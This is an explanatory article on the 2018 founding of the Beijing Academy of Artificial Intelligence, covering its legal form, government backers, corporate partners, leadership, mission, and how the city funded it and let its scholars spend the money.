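# The founding of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence in 2018 and its government backing

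## What a new-type research institution is and why Beijing used the form

The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), in Chinese Zhiyuan (智源), is a non-profit research institute that works on the theory and core technology of artificial intelligence. It opened in Beijing on 14 November 2018 with money from the city government and support from China's Ministry of Science and Technology. Chinese officials class it as a "new-type research institution" (新型研发机构). Such an institution is an independent legal body for research and development, with mixed funding, a board, and more freedom in hiring than a traditional state institute.

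The ministry sets national science policy and runs the national research programmes. Beijing's own science department, the Beijing Science and Technology Commission, became BAAI's main early funder. The government of Haidian District also helped to set the academy up. Haidian contains Peking University, Tsinghua University and Zhongguancun, China's first national high-technology zone. 北京市经济和信息化委员会's *北京人工智能产业发展白皮书* (2018), a white paper from the city's economy and information technology commission, reports that Beijing had 1,070 AI companies in May 2018. That was about a quarter of the national total, and 61% of them were in Haidian.

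In 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan. Under the plan, Chinese AI was to keep level with the most advanced in the world by 2020. China was to make major breakthroughs in basic theory and lead in some technologies by 2025, then lead in theory, technology and applications and be a major world centre of AI innovation by 2030. At the end of 2017, Beijing's Party committee and city government issued their own guidance with a shorter timetable. They wanted the city to have the beginnings of a globally influential AI centre by 2020 and to have produced original theoretical work.

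The white paper judged Beijing's original research to be far behind that of the United States. It also found too few senior researchers and noted that housing and schooling costs made them hard to keep. In June 2018 its compilers placed some of their hopes in a different body, the Beijing Frontier International Institute of Artificial Intelligence (北京前沿国际人工智能研究院), which had started under the economy commission's guidance with a similar mission. BAAI was therefore not the first institute that Beijing officials had backed for original AI research. BAAI's president, Huang Tiejun, tied its work to the national 2030 goal at the academy's conference in October 2019, according to Huanqiu's news report *2019北京智源大会在京开幕 中外学术大咖共话人工智能研究前沿* (2019).

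### The trouble with state institutes

China built its research institutes after 1949 largely on the Soviet pattern. *科技创新创业与新型研发机构建设* (胡, 2020), a lecture on the history of China's research reforms, describes how state institutes, universities, industrial ministries and the defence sector each did their own research in closed vertical systems, while the government assigned resources by administrative order. From 1985, successive reforms tried to connect research to the economy.

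One of those reforms turned some institutes that belonged to central ministries into companies. *借鉴企业管理核心理念，健全中国科研院所治理体系* (许, 丁 and 刘, 2025), an article on what research institutes can learn from company management, reports that the converted institutes got better at engineering but worse at basic research and at training top scientists. Its lead author, Xu Qiang, gives an email address at the Beijing Science and Technology Commission and shares a name with the official who headed it in 2019, so he is probably an insider with a stake in the city's reforms.

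Most institutes stayed public institutions (事业单位), non-profit bodies that a government department creates and leads. Their money comes mainly from central and local budgets, and a government staffing office must approve how many posts they have. 许 and colleagues complain that the founding department, which controls an institute's people, money and property, either leaves it alone or controls it too tightly. Only government departments may found one, so private and foreign investors cannot take a stake as they could in a company, and businesses mostly take part through single commissioned projects. Rules issued in 2017 allowed central institutes to set up boards where conditions permitted, but most did not, and a director working under a Party committee usually still ran the institute.

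*China gives researchers more autonomy on funding, decision-making* (Liu, 2018) also listed complicated funding procedures among the long-standing problems of Chinese research when the State Council moved to give scientists more freedom in July 2018. Six months later, a State Council circular still named budget adjustments, equipment purchases, pay and the movement of staff as unsolved problems, according to China Daily's *Research staff to be given more autonomy* (2019). The central government was trying to loosen the old institutes' rules while the city of Beijing was founding new institutes that could begin without some of them.

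The southern province of Guangdong used the form before Beijing did. 科技日报 (2018), the ministry-linked Science and Technology Daily, reported that the province had 219 new-type institutions by the end of 2017. People there called them "four unlikes", because they were not quite universities, institutes, companies or public institutions, and said they lacked administrative rank, government funding and a staff quota. The province had reclassified its 69 provincial institutes in 1999 and stopped covering all their costs. According to a deputy head of its science department, the old institutes then coped badly with the market, and new bodies emerged to fill the gap. The new bodies had to support themselves financially, and by the end of 2017 they had launched or incubated an estimated 4,660 companies. Beijing adopted the flexibility but, as its later institutes show, continued to provide government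 funding.

### Three legal forms

China's Ministry of Science and Technology set national rules for new-type research institutions in its *Guiding Opinions on Promoting the Development of New-Style Research and Development Institutions* (2019), dated 12 September, ten months after BAAI opened. The rules therefore cannot have governed the choices BAAI's founders made in 2018, but they show what the ministry came to expect of such institutions. They allow a new-type research institution to register as a public institution, a private non-enterprise unit (民办非企业单位) or an enterprise. The translators' notes in the English version from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) explain the first two forms.

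| Legal form | Who runs it | Usual funding | Profits | Tax terms in the Guiding Opinions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public institution | A government department creates and leads it | Full or partial government money in most cases | Non-profit | None specific to this form |
| Private non-enterprise unit | A private person or social organisation | Non-government money | No dividends to funders; surplus goes mainly to running costs, development and research | Relief on income tax for qualifying non-profits, on staff income from commercialised research, and on imports for research |
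| Enterprise | Its owners, under company registration rules | Investment and sales | Dividends lawful but discouraged | Extra pre-tax deduction for research spending; further relief for accredited high-tech firms |

New-type research institutions can be state-run or state-funded. CSET introduces them as bodies that "are not state-run", but one of the three permitted forms is the public institution, which the state runs by definition. Beijing has used a "three-no" version of that form, with no staff quota, no administrative rank and no staff budget. Private (民办) non-enterprise units can also receive government money, although CSET's translators describe them as non-profits without government funding. The ministry's document allows local governments to pay for the buildings, equipment and operating costs of new-type institutions whatever their legal form. BAAI, which took the private form,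 opened with city money.

Serving civil servants cannot join the board of a private non-enterprise unit, as 许 and colleagues explain, so a government that funds one needs another way to take part in major decisions. They recommend a strategic guidance committee to consider strategy, major resources, commercialisation and evaluation, and they list BAAI among the bodies that have one.

None of the three forms fits the job well. 胡, 张 and 于 (2025) studied the mismatch in *新型研发机构业务运行与法人身份的属性矛盾*, using the ministry's 2022 survey of 2,412 new-type institutions. Under China's science law, these bodies are meant to do both public-interest research and market work, but the Civil Code assigns every legal person to one or the other. They conclude that this conflict holds back the mixed work the bodies exist to do, and may push them into becoming ordinary institutes or companies.

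### How the ministry wants such a body to run

The Chinese Ministry of Science and Technology says that the articles of association of an institution with several investors should specify the board's duties and composition, how its chair and members are chosen, the institution's main sources of money, the scope of its work, and how it handles business income and returns from government-supplied resources. The board should in principle include funders, experts from industry and the field, and representatives of the institution. It chooses the head of the institution, amends the articles, and reviews development plans, yearly work plans, budgets and pay.

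The head, whose title may be president, director or general manager, is usually the legal representative. He or she runs the research and daily management and answers to the board. An advisory committee gives opinions on strategy, major scientific questions, research integrity and ethics. The institution picks its own research topics, forms and dissolves teams, recruits openly and pays market salaries. University staff may work there part-time under a contract between the two employers.

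The ministry also calls on new-type institutions to set up a Party organisation in line with the Communist Party's charter, to strengthen political guidance and ensure the Party's leadership. The national rules do not specify how this organisation and the board divide their work. 许 and colleagues write that in companies with state capital, the Party organisation discusses major business first and then passes its views to the board and managers. The independence of a new-type institution's board depends a good deal on whether the institution follows the same order.

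The ministry asks the institutions to have "relatively stable sources of income": funders' contributions, earnings from developing, transferring and advising on technology, government purchases of services, and research grants. They may compete for national research programmes on the usual terms. They may also reward staff who commercialise their work with shares, options or part of the project income. CSET treats these rewards as central because state laboratories had long struggled to turn discoveries into products.

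Each institution should evaluate its own work using indicators suited to the type of work, with weight on quality and users' views. The Chinese Ministry of Science and Technology carries out follow-up evaluations and keeps a national database, while local science departments monitor the institutions in their area and make "dynamic adjustments". Local governments may tie their support to the results, so an institute that depends mainly on city money could lose funding after a poor review.

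Whoever organises an institution is responsible for it, and whoever establishes it can dissolve it (谁举办、谁负责，谁设立、谁撤销). The ministry defines the organiser as the supervising department or the funder, which must support the institution's work and stop it from expanding into other fields. The rule does not require the board to agree to a closure. An institution can therefore have its own legal personality, its own articles and wide freedom over research while its founder keeps the power to dissolve it.

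### Beijing's rules and earlier institutes

Beijing had its own rules before the ministry did, in the city government's trial measures for supporting world-class new-type research institutions (京政字〔2018〕1号). The document was the first in its series for 2018, so it very probably predates BAAI's launch that November. The evidence for how the measures worked at BAAI is thin and comes from a speech Huang gave in October 2019. Huanqiu reported him as saying that the academy had spent its first year trying out new arrangements in the spirit of the document. He said it gave targeted support to key people while leaving the rights of their universities and companies intact, and encouraged free exploration while organising work on major research directions. His account does not give the terms the city set on money, staffing or supervision.

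City leaders did base their hopes for the academy largely on its form. At the same conference Yin Yong, a vice-mayor, called BAAI a new-type research institution that Beijing strongly supported, and hoped that new ways of organising research would help it attract leading scientists from around the world and produce original results. Two weeks earlier, in *Policies and Measures for Deepening the Reform* (2019), the Beijing Municipal People's Government had promised such institutions autonomy over hiring, professional titles, spending and management.

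The oldest local model is the National Institute of Biological Sciences, which the city counts as its first new-type institution and a testing ground for reform. The Beijing Academy of Quantum Information Sciences and the Chinese Institute for Brain Research are closer to BAAI in time and purpose. At both, a board sets research directions, appoints the head, and decides on the annual budget and commercialisation, while the scientists decide whom to hire, what to study and which equipment to buy. The brain institute has also tried out joint directors. In seven years it recruited 37 principal investigators, hired 378 research staff with an average age of 31 on market terms, and produced two brain-computer interface systems, one semi-invasive and one invasive. These figures come from 许 and colleagues, who present the institute as a success but do not compare it with a conventional one.

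By May 2026 Beijing had ten such institutions, according to *10 New-Type R&D Institutions Give Rise to a Beijing Model* (2026), a page on the city government's website. The page says they have long-term, stable funding and freedom over their research directions and money, and are evaluated by milestones over long cycles. It also reports that Beijing teams published more than 340 papers in leading journals such as *Cell*, *Nature* and *Science* in 2025, about half the national total. That figure covers every research team in the city, including those at old institutes and universities, so it is weak evidence that the new form works.

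Outside assessments are more reserved. In *新型研发机构建设的经验与启示* (2022), 孙, 高 and colleagues at the ministry's evaluation centre studied eight Beijing institutions. They praised the overall design and the new working arrangements but found weaknesses in long-term sustainability, collaboration and attracting talent. Funders that give scientists more freedom may also have little control over how they use it, because some boards are weak. At some new-type institutions, 许 and colleagues observe, board members do not represent the funders, nobody is clearly responsible, and insiders have too much control. At others, the board consists of eminent academicians and university presidents who are too busy to govern.

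吴 and 吴 (2025), in *An institutional economic analysis of the development of China's new R&D institutions*, explain what is new about the form in terms of transaction costs, the effort that people and organisations spend on arranging to work together. A new-type institution combines arrangements that China otherwise keeps separate, which makes cooperation easier and gives researchers stronger incentives. In their view, its core business is to provide technology that a whole industry can share and to incubate companies. They sort the institutions they studied into four types and find that those devoted to basic research and those that develop products both depart seriously from this standard model.

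Beijing's institutes mostly do basic research, so by this measure they are unusual for new-type institutions. In *新型研发机构功能定位的实现机制研究*, 于, 胡 and 王 (2024) compared BAAI with the quantum academy and the Beijing Institute of Collaborative Innovation. They found that mixed funding, board decisions and flexible research spending helped the three bodies bring different partners together, but that the new arrangements mainly served research and had brought little innovation in moving results into industry. The city's wish to hire and fund scientists outside the rules that bound its older institutes therefore explains its choice of the form better than the usual justification, better commercialisation, does.

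## Launching the academy: partners, leaders and mission

BAAI opened on 14 November 2018, the first day of an international technology transfer convention in Beijing. The minister of science and technology, Wang Zhigang, and the mayor of Beijing, Chen Jining, witnessed the founding. Deng (2018) reported for Peking University, in *Professor Huang Tiejun becomes the first dean of Beijing Academy of Artificial*, that Xu Qiang, director of the Beijing Science and Technology Commission, attended the unveiling. Huang Tiejun, who headed Peking University's computer science department, became BAAI's first dean. His Chinese title, 院长, can be translated as dean, president or principal, and English-language accounts use all three.

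The city issued its AI plan, the Zhiyuan Action Plan, on the same day. According to Xinhua's *Beijing issues action plan to promote AI industry* (2018), the plan called for frontier research, breakthroughs in AI theories, methods, tools and systems, and deeper application of the technology. BAAI was to build an open AI service platform with Beijing's universities and leading AI companies. The state news agency presented both the plan and the institute as ways to promote the AI industry, and noted that the central government had promised a month earlier to speed up AI development.

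*AI Politics Is Local* (2020), a profile by DigiChina, a Stanford University project on Chinese technology policy, lists the plan's four tasks as Xu described them. Beijing would build an open-source platform with public data, programming frameworks and computing power. It would set up a high-level joint laboratory to work on basic questions, including ethics, and home-grown innovation, and it would find, gather and train elite researchers. It would also become a global hub by bringing companies and universities together and holding international AI summits.

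DigiChina found no major public document behind the plan and no specific goals, and concluded that this would make its success hard to judge. The projects that can be traced are BAAI itself, its funding programme for individual scientists, its joint laboratory with the computer vision company Megvii, and China's first national pilot zone for AI, in Beijing. ChinAI's *Dispatch from the Beijing Academy of AI Conference (BAAI) 2019* (2019), an issue of a newsletter that translates Chinese writing on AI, calls BAAI an "implementing body" for the plan. Without published targets, that role gave BAAI a general direction but few duties that outsiders could check.

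### Who founded it

Accounts of the founding differ mainly in how much credit they give the ministry. Xinhua used the phrase "under the guidance of" the ministry and the city government to describe the action plan. The same report says Beijing established the institute, and it links the ministry to BAAI only through the plan.

Deng groups BAAI with the city's brain research and quantum information institutes and places all three under the "direction and support" of the city and Haidian District. This phrase describes a lasting relationship, whereas Xinhua reported a single act. It omits the ministry, although Deng's article names the minister as a witness. Because the article is based on a Chinese original, "direction" may mean only guidance, and the phrase does not establish whether the city could choose the dean or the research topics.

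Three years after the launch, Beijing Daily wrote in an article on the city government's English website that the commission and Haidian District had "launched" the academy. ChinAI had given the same account in 2019, with the ministry, universities and companies as supporters. This version is the most exact because it names the two offices that did the work. According to Huanqiu, Zhang Guanglian, a deputy director of the commission, said at a BAAI event in April 2019 that the commission provided money, while Haidian provided office space and help through its policies for attracting talent. However, the word "launched" does not identify BAAI's organiser as defined in the ministry's 2019 rules. The commission is the most likely candidate because it was the main early funder.

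DigiChina gives the ministry a larger role than other accounts do, reporting that the ministry and the city together announced the plan and established BAAI. Du (2021), a technology journalist, likewise wrote in *Chinese AI lab challenges Google, OpenAI with a model of 1.75 trillion* that both had given significant help in forming and funding it. But Zhang Guanglian's speech makes an equal partnership unlikely. Five months after the launch, he said that the city would next seek support from the ministry and other departments so that it could take on parts of the national AI research programme.

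The commission and Haidian most probably set BAAI up on the city government's behalf, while the ministry guided the action plan and endorsed the new institute. A minister's presence at the unveiling is good evidence of political backing, but it doesn't show that the ministry funded or controlled BAAI.

### The founding partners

Huanqiu reported in April 2019 that the academy brought together Peking University, Tsinghua University and five companies: Baidu, which runs China's main search engine; the phone maker Xiaomi; ByteDance, which owns TikTok; the delivery company Meituan; and Megvii. DigiChina and ChinAI also list the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the country's largest research organisation. On its recruitment page at Tsinghua, BAAI includes unnamed "research institutes" among its founding members, which fits the longer list.

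The terms of joining are less clear. The three lists describe the partners' role differently. Huanqiu says BAAI brought them together, DigiChina says they gave "backing", and ChinAI says they gave support. None mentions a membership fee, a share of the costs or a vote, so a partner may have contributed money, staff, data or only its name.

Some partners' later roles are better documented. Peking University's head of computer science became the dean, and Tang Jie, a computer science professor at Tsinghua, became a deputy dean. Megvii opened the first joint laboratory with BAAI in April 2019. According to Du, by 2021 the institute's governing board included Wang Haifeng of Baidu, Sun Jian of Megvii, Cui Baoqiu of Xiaomi and the Peking University professor Zhu Song-Chun. At least three of the five companies therefore had people on the board. Du does not say whether these members represented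 their employers or sat as individual experts. Du's list, which is only partial, includes no one from ByteDance or Meituan.

### Zhang Hongjiang and Huang Tiejun

Zhang Hongjiang, the chairman, came from industry. He earned a doctorate in Denmark and worked at a research institute of the National University of Singapore before moving in 1995 to HP Labs, Hewlett-Packard's research arm in California. He returned to China in 1999 and helped build Microsoft's business there, according to *Where Does China Stand in the AI Wave?* (Bit Wise, 2024), an article by a pseudonymous writer on Chinese AI policy. He was one of about a dozen co-founders of Microsoft Research Asia, the company's Beijing laboratory, and became its assistant managing director.

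His later posts at Microsoft were closer to products. SCAI's *Hongjiang ZHANG* (2023), a biography for a Singapore government conference on AI, lists him as managing director of Microsoft's Advanced Technology Center and chief technology officer of its research and development group for Asia and the Pacific. He then became chief executive of the Chinese software company Kingsoft and founded its cloud business. He had helped to start a well-known research laboratory and had run a large company, experience that a new institute seeking both scientists and corporate partners could use.

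In 2017 Zhang joined Source Code Capital, a Beijing venture capital firm. Bit Wise lists ByteDance and Meituan, both founding partners of BAAI, among the firm's notable investments. The connection may have made it easier to recruit them, though Bit Wise does not suggest that Zhang brought them in.

Huang and Tang both kept their university posts while working for BAAI. This let the academy start with senior scientists, but it had to share their time with their universities.

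Zhang's Chinese title, 理事长, means chairman of the board. The board and the head of the institute probably divided the work much as their counterparts did at Beijing's brain and quantum institutes. Zhang's and Huang's public duties fit this division. Huang presented the scientists' funding programme in April 2019 and reported on the academy's first year at its conference that October, while Zhang chaired the opening session. The two posts were not wholly separate, however, because by 2021 Huang was vice-chairman as well as head of the institute, according to Du.

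Zhang and Huang are each founders in a limited sense. Du writes that Zhang "led the project that eventually resulted in BAAI's founding", and Bit Wise calls him "a founding chairman". These phrases credit him as the organiser and first senior figure, but not as the legal founder or the source of the money. Du gives no details of the project, such as who commissioned it or when it began. Deng's report of the launch names Huang as first dean and does not mention Zhang. Huang talked about BAAI's purpose in his 2025 and 2026 interviews, but the published English versions contain no account of who first proposed it. It is therefore still uncertain how much of the idea came from scientists and how much from officials.

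### The mission

At its launch, BAAI's stated mission was to do basic research in AI, produce original innovations and gather top researchers, so that Beijing could become the world's leading centre for AI innovation. On basic research, BAAI later said it would encourage scientists to explore "no man's land" (无人区), meaning problems that nobody yet knew how to approach. Huang gave the fullest account of the mission in October 2019. Huanqiu reported that he wanted Beijing to become a global source of academic ideas, basic theory, top talent, business innovation and development policy in AI.

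Beijing Daily reported that by 2021 the academy had set a goal of becoming one of the world's top three AI research institutions within its first ten years and producing more than three results with great international influence and industrial value. It also wanted Beijing to be among the top three AI cities by 2028. These goals are more definite than anything known from the action plan, although the article does not specify who would do the ranking or how.

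In 2019, Huang justified starting with fundamentals on the grounds that AI was still at an early stage. He said people in the field should recognise this during the boom and lay solid foundations for later work. Li Meng, a vice-minister of science and technology, made a similar argument at the same conference, according to Huanqiu. He thought human-level AI was still distant, and he warned against both dismissing the technology and treating it with awe. He said researchers had to resist temptation during an AI "spring" and keep working on basic research and core technologies. For the city, the focus on fundamentals was also a response to the weakness in original research that its 2018 white paper had described.

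Huang has since told the Beijing News that BAAI's task is "doing what universities can't do and what enterprises are reluctant to do", according to *Huang Tiejun* (2025), a notice from his laboratory at Peking University. In a 2026 interview, which appears in English as Geopolitechs' *BAAI Chairman Huang Tiejun*, he explained that a professor can explore theory alone, but building a complete system takes a team and money. By the time a university group has spent a year raising funds, the technology may have moved on. Companies have the money but prefer methods that others have already proved. BAAI has fairly stable funding and teams, he said, so it can try an unproven method first and leave companies to turn it into products if it works.

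This argument fits BAAI's later work better than its first year. Huang's example was a large AI model that BAAI built itself, whereas in 2019 the academy mostly funded scientists who stayed at their universities. DigiChina described the early strategy as providing space and funding and letting the experts do the rest, within limits on the research areas. Beijing Daily reported that by 2021 BAAI had more than 160 full-time researchers and engineers and 94 part-time scholars, and gave engineering the same weight as research. Huang's argument is therefore partly a justification after the fact, though a reasonable one for an institute with its own engineers.

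The academy focused on fundamentals, but the action plan also included applications from the start. Zhang Guanglian announced in April 2019 that the city would set up a Zhiyuan fund to share the risks of AI start-ups. Two years later, according to Du, BAAI planned to gather the interfaces to its models into a platform that might one day earn money. Huang now calls the start-ups that have come out of the academy a by-product.

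Jeff Ding, the editor of ChinAI, doubted in 2019 that BAAI was adding much to advanced research. Huang had presented Objects365, a large set of labelled images for training software to recognise objects, as an achievement of the academy. Ding pointed out that Megvii had written the paper describing it and had thanked BAAI as one of three funders. He asked why Megvii would not just work with a university, and suspected that BAAI's contribution was mostly publicity aimed at officials. He was more impressed by Peng Cheng Laboratory, a government institute in Shenzhen that offered researchers a large computing cluster. His criticism did not extend to BAAI's work on ethics and safety.

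His point about Objects365 is fair, since extra money for a project that already has two public funders is a modest contribution. But his verdict on the whole institute came early, less than a year after the launch. In 2021 BAAI released Wudao 2.0, a model with 1.75 trillion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), about ten times as many as OpenAI's GPT-3. A single funding programme for professors would not have produced it.

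### The organisation by October 2019

Tang Jie was deputy dean for academic affairs, below Zhang and Huang. He presented the plan for joint laboratories in April 2019 and directed the new Center for Open Data Research, which was to write standards for open data, study the technology for sharing it and build a platform where researchers could exchange it. Xu Qiang unveiled the centre with Huang and Tang at the October conference, Huanqiu reported. BAAI planned to build 15 data sets over three years. The centre was the part of BAAI closest to the open platform in the action plan.

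Zeng Yi led the Research Center for Artificial Intelligence Ethics and Safety. In May 2019 the center released the Beijing AI Principles, a statement on how people should develop, use and govern AI. DigiChina counts them among the first AI guidelines from a government-backed Chinese organisation to address privacy, freedom and rights. It expected them to influence later regulation, but said they were still vague and that putting them into practice would require work with companies.

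A seven-member academic committee, chaired by the Tsinghua computer scientist Zhang Bo, gave the institute outside scientific advice. The other members Huanqiu named were Gao Wen of Peking University, who also directed Peng Cheng Laboratory; John Hopcroft, a winner of the Turing Award (computer science's highest honour); Michael I. Jordan of Berkeley; Zhu Song-Chun, then at the University of California, Los Angeles; and Steve Furber of Manchester. All seven members were scientists, so city officials had no formal seat on the committee. It first met during the October conference, nearly a year after the launch. By then BAAI had chosen its first research directions and most of its first scholars, so the committee can have had little collective influence on those choices.

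The research directions changed little in this period. DigiChina lists the mathematical foundations of AI, machine learning, system structures and chips, and information search and extraction. Huang's list in October 2019 also included natural language understanding, the field of BAAI's later, best-known models.

The conference became an annual event. About 1,500 people attended the first, on 31 October and 1 November 2019, and by the eighth, on 12 and 13 June 2026, the series had drawn more than 600,000 registered participants, according to *Turing Award winners speak at Beijing AI conference* (闫, 2026).

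## Paying for the academy and letting scientists spend the money

According to Huanqiu, Zhang Guanglian said in a speech at BAAI's April 2019 event that the Beijing Science and Technology Commission had provided 340 million yuan in total for 2018 and 2019, about 51 million US dollars at the time. This is the firmest figure for the academy's early funding, but he did not split it between the two years. Because he spoke in April, the total probably included money that the commission had promised but not yet paid.

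The commission reports in its 2019 accounts, *2019年度部门决算*, that it spent 4.79 billion yuan that year and slightly more the year before. BAAI's 340 million yuan was about 3.5% of the two-year total, but that was a lot for one institute in one field. BAAI's grant averaged 170 million yuan a year, while the city's natural science foundation, which funds work across the sciences, spent 265 million yuan on 1,078 projects in 2019.

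The average is a rough guide, because BAAI existed for less than seven weeks of 2018. The commission's project budget for that year, *北京市科学技术委员会一般公共预算项目支出表*, lists 50 million yuan for setting up the quantum academy and 100 million for running the National Institute of Biological Sciences, but nothing for BAAI among the projects the commission ran itself. The commission may have used its 70 million yuan reserve or moved money from another project. It may also have meant most of the 340 million for 2019, in which case BAAI had far more than 170 million yuan for its first full year.

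Haidian District also provided offices and talent policies. Nobody estimated their monetary value, so the 340 million understates what local government gave. In May 2019 the district issued *Fifteen Measures for Accelerating the Innovation-driven Development of Artificial Intelligence*, which applied to its whole AI sector and aimed to bring top AI talent to the Zhongguancun area.

### Money from the national programme

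All of this money was local. The city hoped to join a national programme next, called Science and Technology Innovation 2030. In October 2019 the vice-minister Li Meng promised the city that his ministry would help with talent, basic theory, shared technology and service platforms, Huanqiu reported. He named no sum for BAAI.

The programme later offered money for AI research. In its 2020 call for applications, *科技创新2030—“新一代人工智能”重大项目2020年度项目申报指南*, the Ministry of Science and Technology planned to spend 560 million yuan on 22 research tasks. Its 2022 call, *科技创新2030—“新一代人工智能”重大项目2022年度项目申报指南*, offered 472 million yuan for 16 tasks. The 2022 call also set aside 40 million yuan for young scientists working on basic theory, in up to eight projects of no more than 5 million yuan each. The calls do not list the winners, so it remains unclear whether BAAI led or joined any of these projects.

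Even a successful bid would probably have made little difference to BAAI's finances. The 2020 call offered an average of about 25 million yuan per task, for projects lasting three to five years. A team that won all the money for an average task would have received between 5 and 8.5 million yuan a year, at most 5% of BAAI's average city grant. Applicants working on general AI technologies or applications also had to raise at least two yuan elsewhere for every yuan from the ministry, and those working on sensing and chips at least one. A national project in these fields would therefore have increased an institute's need for local or company money. The ratios did not cover basic theory, the field closest to BAAI's mission.

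### The Zhiyuan Scholars

BAAI's first large use of its money was the Zhiyuan Scholars programme, which Huang Tiejun presented in April 2019. It had four categories:

- chief scientists, who were leading experts in their fields;
- research project managers, who combined technical and management skills;
- researchers with an established record;
- young scientists.

Huang said the aim was to find the best people, give them money they could spend freely and provide whatever else they needed. They could work on a major basic problem in one of BAAI's chosen directions or explore a question of their own. Huanqiu reported that the scientists would decide the technical route and control staff, money and equipment. BAAI would also try lump-sum funding (经费包干制), under which a lead scientist receives a single sum and may spend it without fixed budget lines.

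City grants normally required a budget from any institution applying for project money in advance, under the 2016 rules *北京市进一步完善财政科研项目和经费管理的若干政策措施*. The city had already simplified this by asking only for the main cost categories, without detailed workings, and by reviewing the budget and research plan together. Lump-sum funding removed the categories as well, so a scholar whose first approach failed could hire a programmer with money meant for a machine without seeking approval.

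BAAI published a list of the first candidates at the April event and described its procedures for choosing scholars as careful and fair, but Huanqiu's account does not cover who judged the candidates, by what criteria, or how many people applied.

The academy planned to select 100 scholars in 2019 and had chosen 69 by the end of October. Xinhua's *Beijing to support 100 AI talents each year* (2019), which relays a Beijing Daily report, describes a longer programme in which BAAI would support 100 scientists each year until 2021 and give each of them more than 500,000 yuan a year. A Zhiyuan Scholar could therefore expect at least twice as much every year as the city's natural science foundation spent on an average project in 2019 (about 246,000 yuan).

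The minimum gives a rough idea of how much of BAAI's money went to the scholars. The last column shows their share if the commission intended nearly all of the 340 million yuan for 2019.

| Number of scholars | Minimum cost for a full year | Share of 170 million yuan | Share of 340 million yuan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 69 | 34.5 million yuan | 20% | 10% |
| 100 | 50 million yuan | 29% | 15% |

These are yearly rates, and BAAI may have spent less on scholars in 2019 because it chose them in stages and may have paid some for only a few months. It may equally have spent more, since half a million yuan was the least a scholar would get and chief scientists probably received more than young ones. Xinhua does not specify whether the sum was research money, personal income or a mixture. In any of these cases, a good part of the city's grant was probably left for other things, such as BAAI's own staff,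 data sets and joint laboratories with companies.

The cost after 2019 depends on what "100 each year" meant. If BAAI intended to keep a group of 100, the minimum cost stayed at 50 million yuan a year. If it intended to add 100 new scholars each year and keep paying the earlier ones, it would have had 300 by 2021, costing at least 150 million yuan a year. The smaller programme looks more likely, since Beijing Daily counted only 94 part-time scholars at the academy in 2021.

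### Laboratories with Megvii and JD.com

BAAI also paid for research inside companies. At the April event Sun Jian, Megvii's chief scientist, and Li Junjie, a deputy head of Haidian District, unveiled the first joint laboratory. Megvii's laboratory was to work on AI model design and image perception. BAAI had sent its first call for proposals only to selected leading AI companies, and several had shown interest. By October it had opened a second laboratory, with the online retailer JD.com, to work on dialogue systems that combine language with other media. Zhou Bowen, a JD.com vice-president, directed it, according to Huanqiu.

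All results produced with a joint laboratory's money and resources would belong to the institution that did the work. BAAI said this differed from the practice at most joint laboratories. It gave companies a strong reason to take part, because a company such as Megvii could accept public money and keep whatever it made. In return, BAAI expected the laboratories to let outside researchers use their facilities, share data and open-source software through its platforms, and hold at least 15 public open days a year, especially for students.

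The rule also prevented BAAI from licensing the results of its laboratories, because it did not own them. Yet the ministry later listed earnings from technology among the income it expected such institutions to have. The city was in effect subsidising research by private companies, and the public's return depended on how much the companies shared.

The Megvii laboratory's first product was Objects365, a public image set that researchers anywhere could use to train and compare their own systems. The first release covered 365 kinds of everyday object in more than 600,000 images, on which annotators had drawn 10 million boxes around objects. Sun planned to reach 2 million images and 24 million boxes within three years. The laboratory also organised a contest using the data, offered 10,000 US dollars to the winner of each track, and invited the winners to speak at a workshop of CVPR, a major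 computer vision conference.

But BAAI released the data set on the day it unveiled the laboratory, so annotators must have drawn most of the 10 million boxes before the formal opening. BAAI may have paid for some of that work during the preparations. It is also possible that Megvii had largely finished the project and the new laboratory provided a place to release it, which would support Jeff Ding's doubts about how much BAAI had added.

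By October BAAI had also released a data set of natural conversations with several turns. The JD.com laboratory had the same subject, but Huanqiu does not name the team that made the data set.

### The city's rules of October 2019

Six months after BAAI announced its lump-sum trial, the city introduced a similar one for other institutions. The Beijing Municipal Government's *Policies and Measures for Deepening the Reform of the Science and Technology* (2019), dated 16 October, provided for a pilot in basic research at selected universities, research institutions and medical institutions with strong results and a good record of research conduct. The project leader could spend the money as the research required, with no limit on the share spent on any type of cost. A "negative list" of forbidden uses would replace budget lines. The measures do not include the list, so it is unclear from them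 how much freedom the pilot allowed in practice.

Scientists outside the pilot got a smaller concession. Their institutions could move money between most budget headings themselves as long as the total stayed the same, though in principle they could not raise indirect costs. They could also approve extra equipment spending on their own and report it when the project ended.

A separate clause covered new-type research institutions. In it, the Beijing Municipal Government promised them autonomy and said it would apply a negative list to the government science money they received. It also barred supervising departments from interfering in matters that an institution's articles of association leave to the institution. This protection depends on the articles, and does not help the scientists if the articles reserve the budget or the choice of director for a funder.

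BAAI's lump-sum trial was probably based on the city's 2018 document on new-type institutions, which Huang cited as BAAI's guide. It cannot have been based on the October measures, because they came later. Those measures had a lasting effect on city grants in general. They are among the stated grounds for the city's 2021 rules on research project money, *北京市科技计划项目（课题）经费管理办法*, which apply to any legal body registered in Beijing that takes on such a project.

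### What could go wrong

The best argument for this design is that scientists doing basic research do not yet know which approach will work, so they cannot say in advance what they will need to buy. A detailed budget forces them to guess and then to ask permission when the guess is wrong. The city accepted that some projects would fail, and promised not to hold researchers responsible for missing their goals if they had worked diligently but chosen the wrong technical route. BAAI had a further reason to let scientists spend freely, because most of its early scholars already had university posts and laboratories, and money without the usual restrictions was one of the few things it could add.

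The same freedom makes misuse harder to detect. An auditor can compare receipts with budget lines, but a negative list rules out only the uses that its writers thought of. In October 2019, the Beijing Municipal Government reduced other checks too. It generally exempted projects of less than three years from inspection while they were under way, and it told auditors not to report problems that an institution's internal audit had already found and corrected. These changes would reduce researchers' paperwork but leave outsiders with less information about what had gone wrong.

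The commission's own reviews were mostly light. According to its accounts, it evaluated 71 of its 172 projects for 2019, 70 of them by a simplified procedure, and none scored below 75 out of 100. The only full review was of a water management project. The accounts do not show whether BAAI's grant was among the 71, and they contain no evidence of misuse at the academy.

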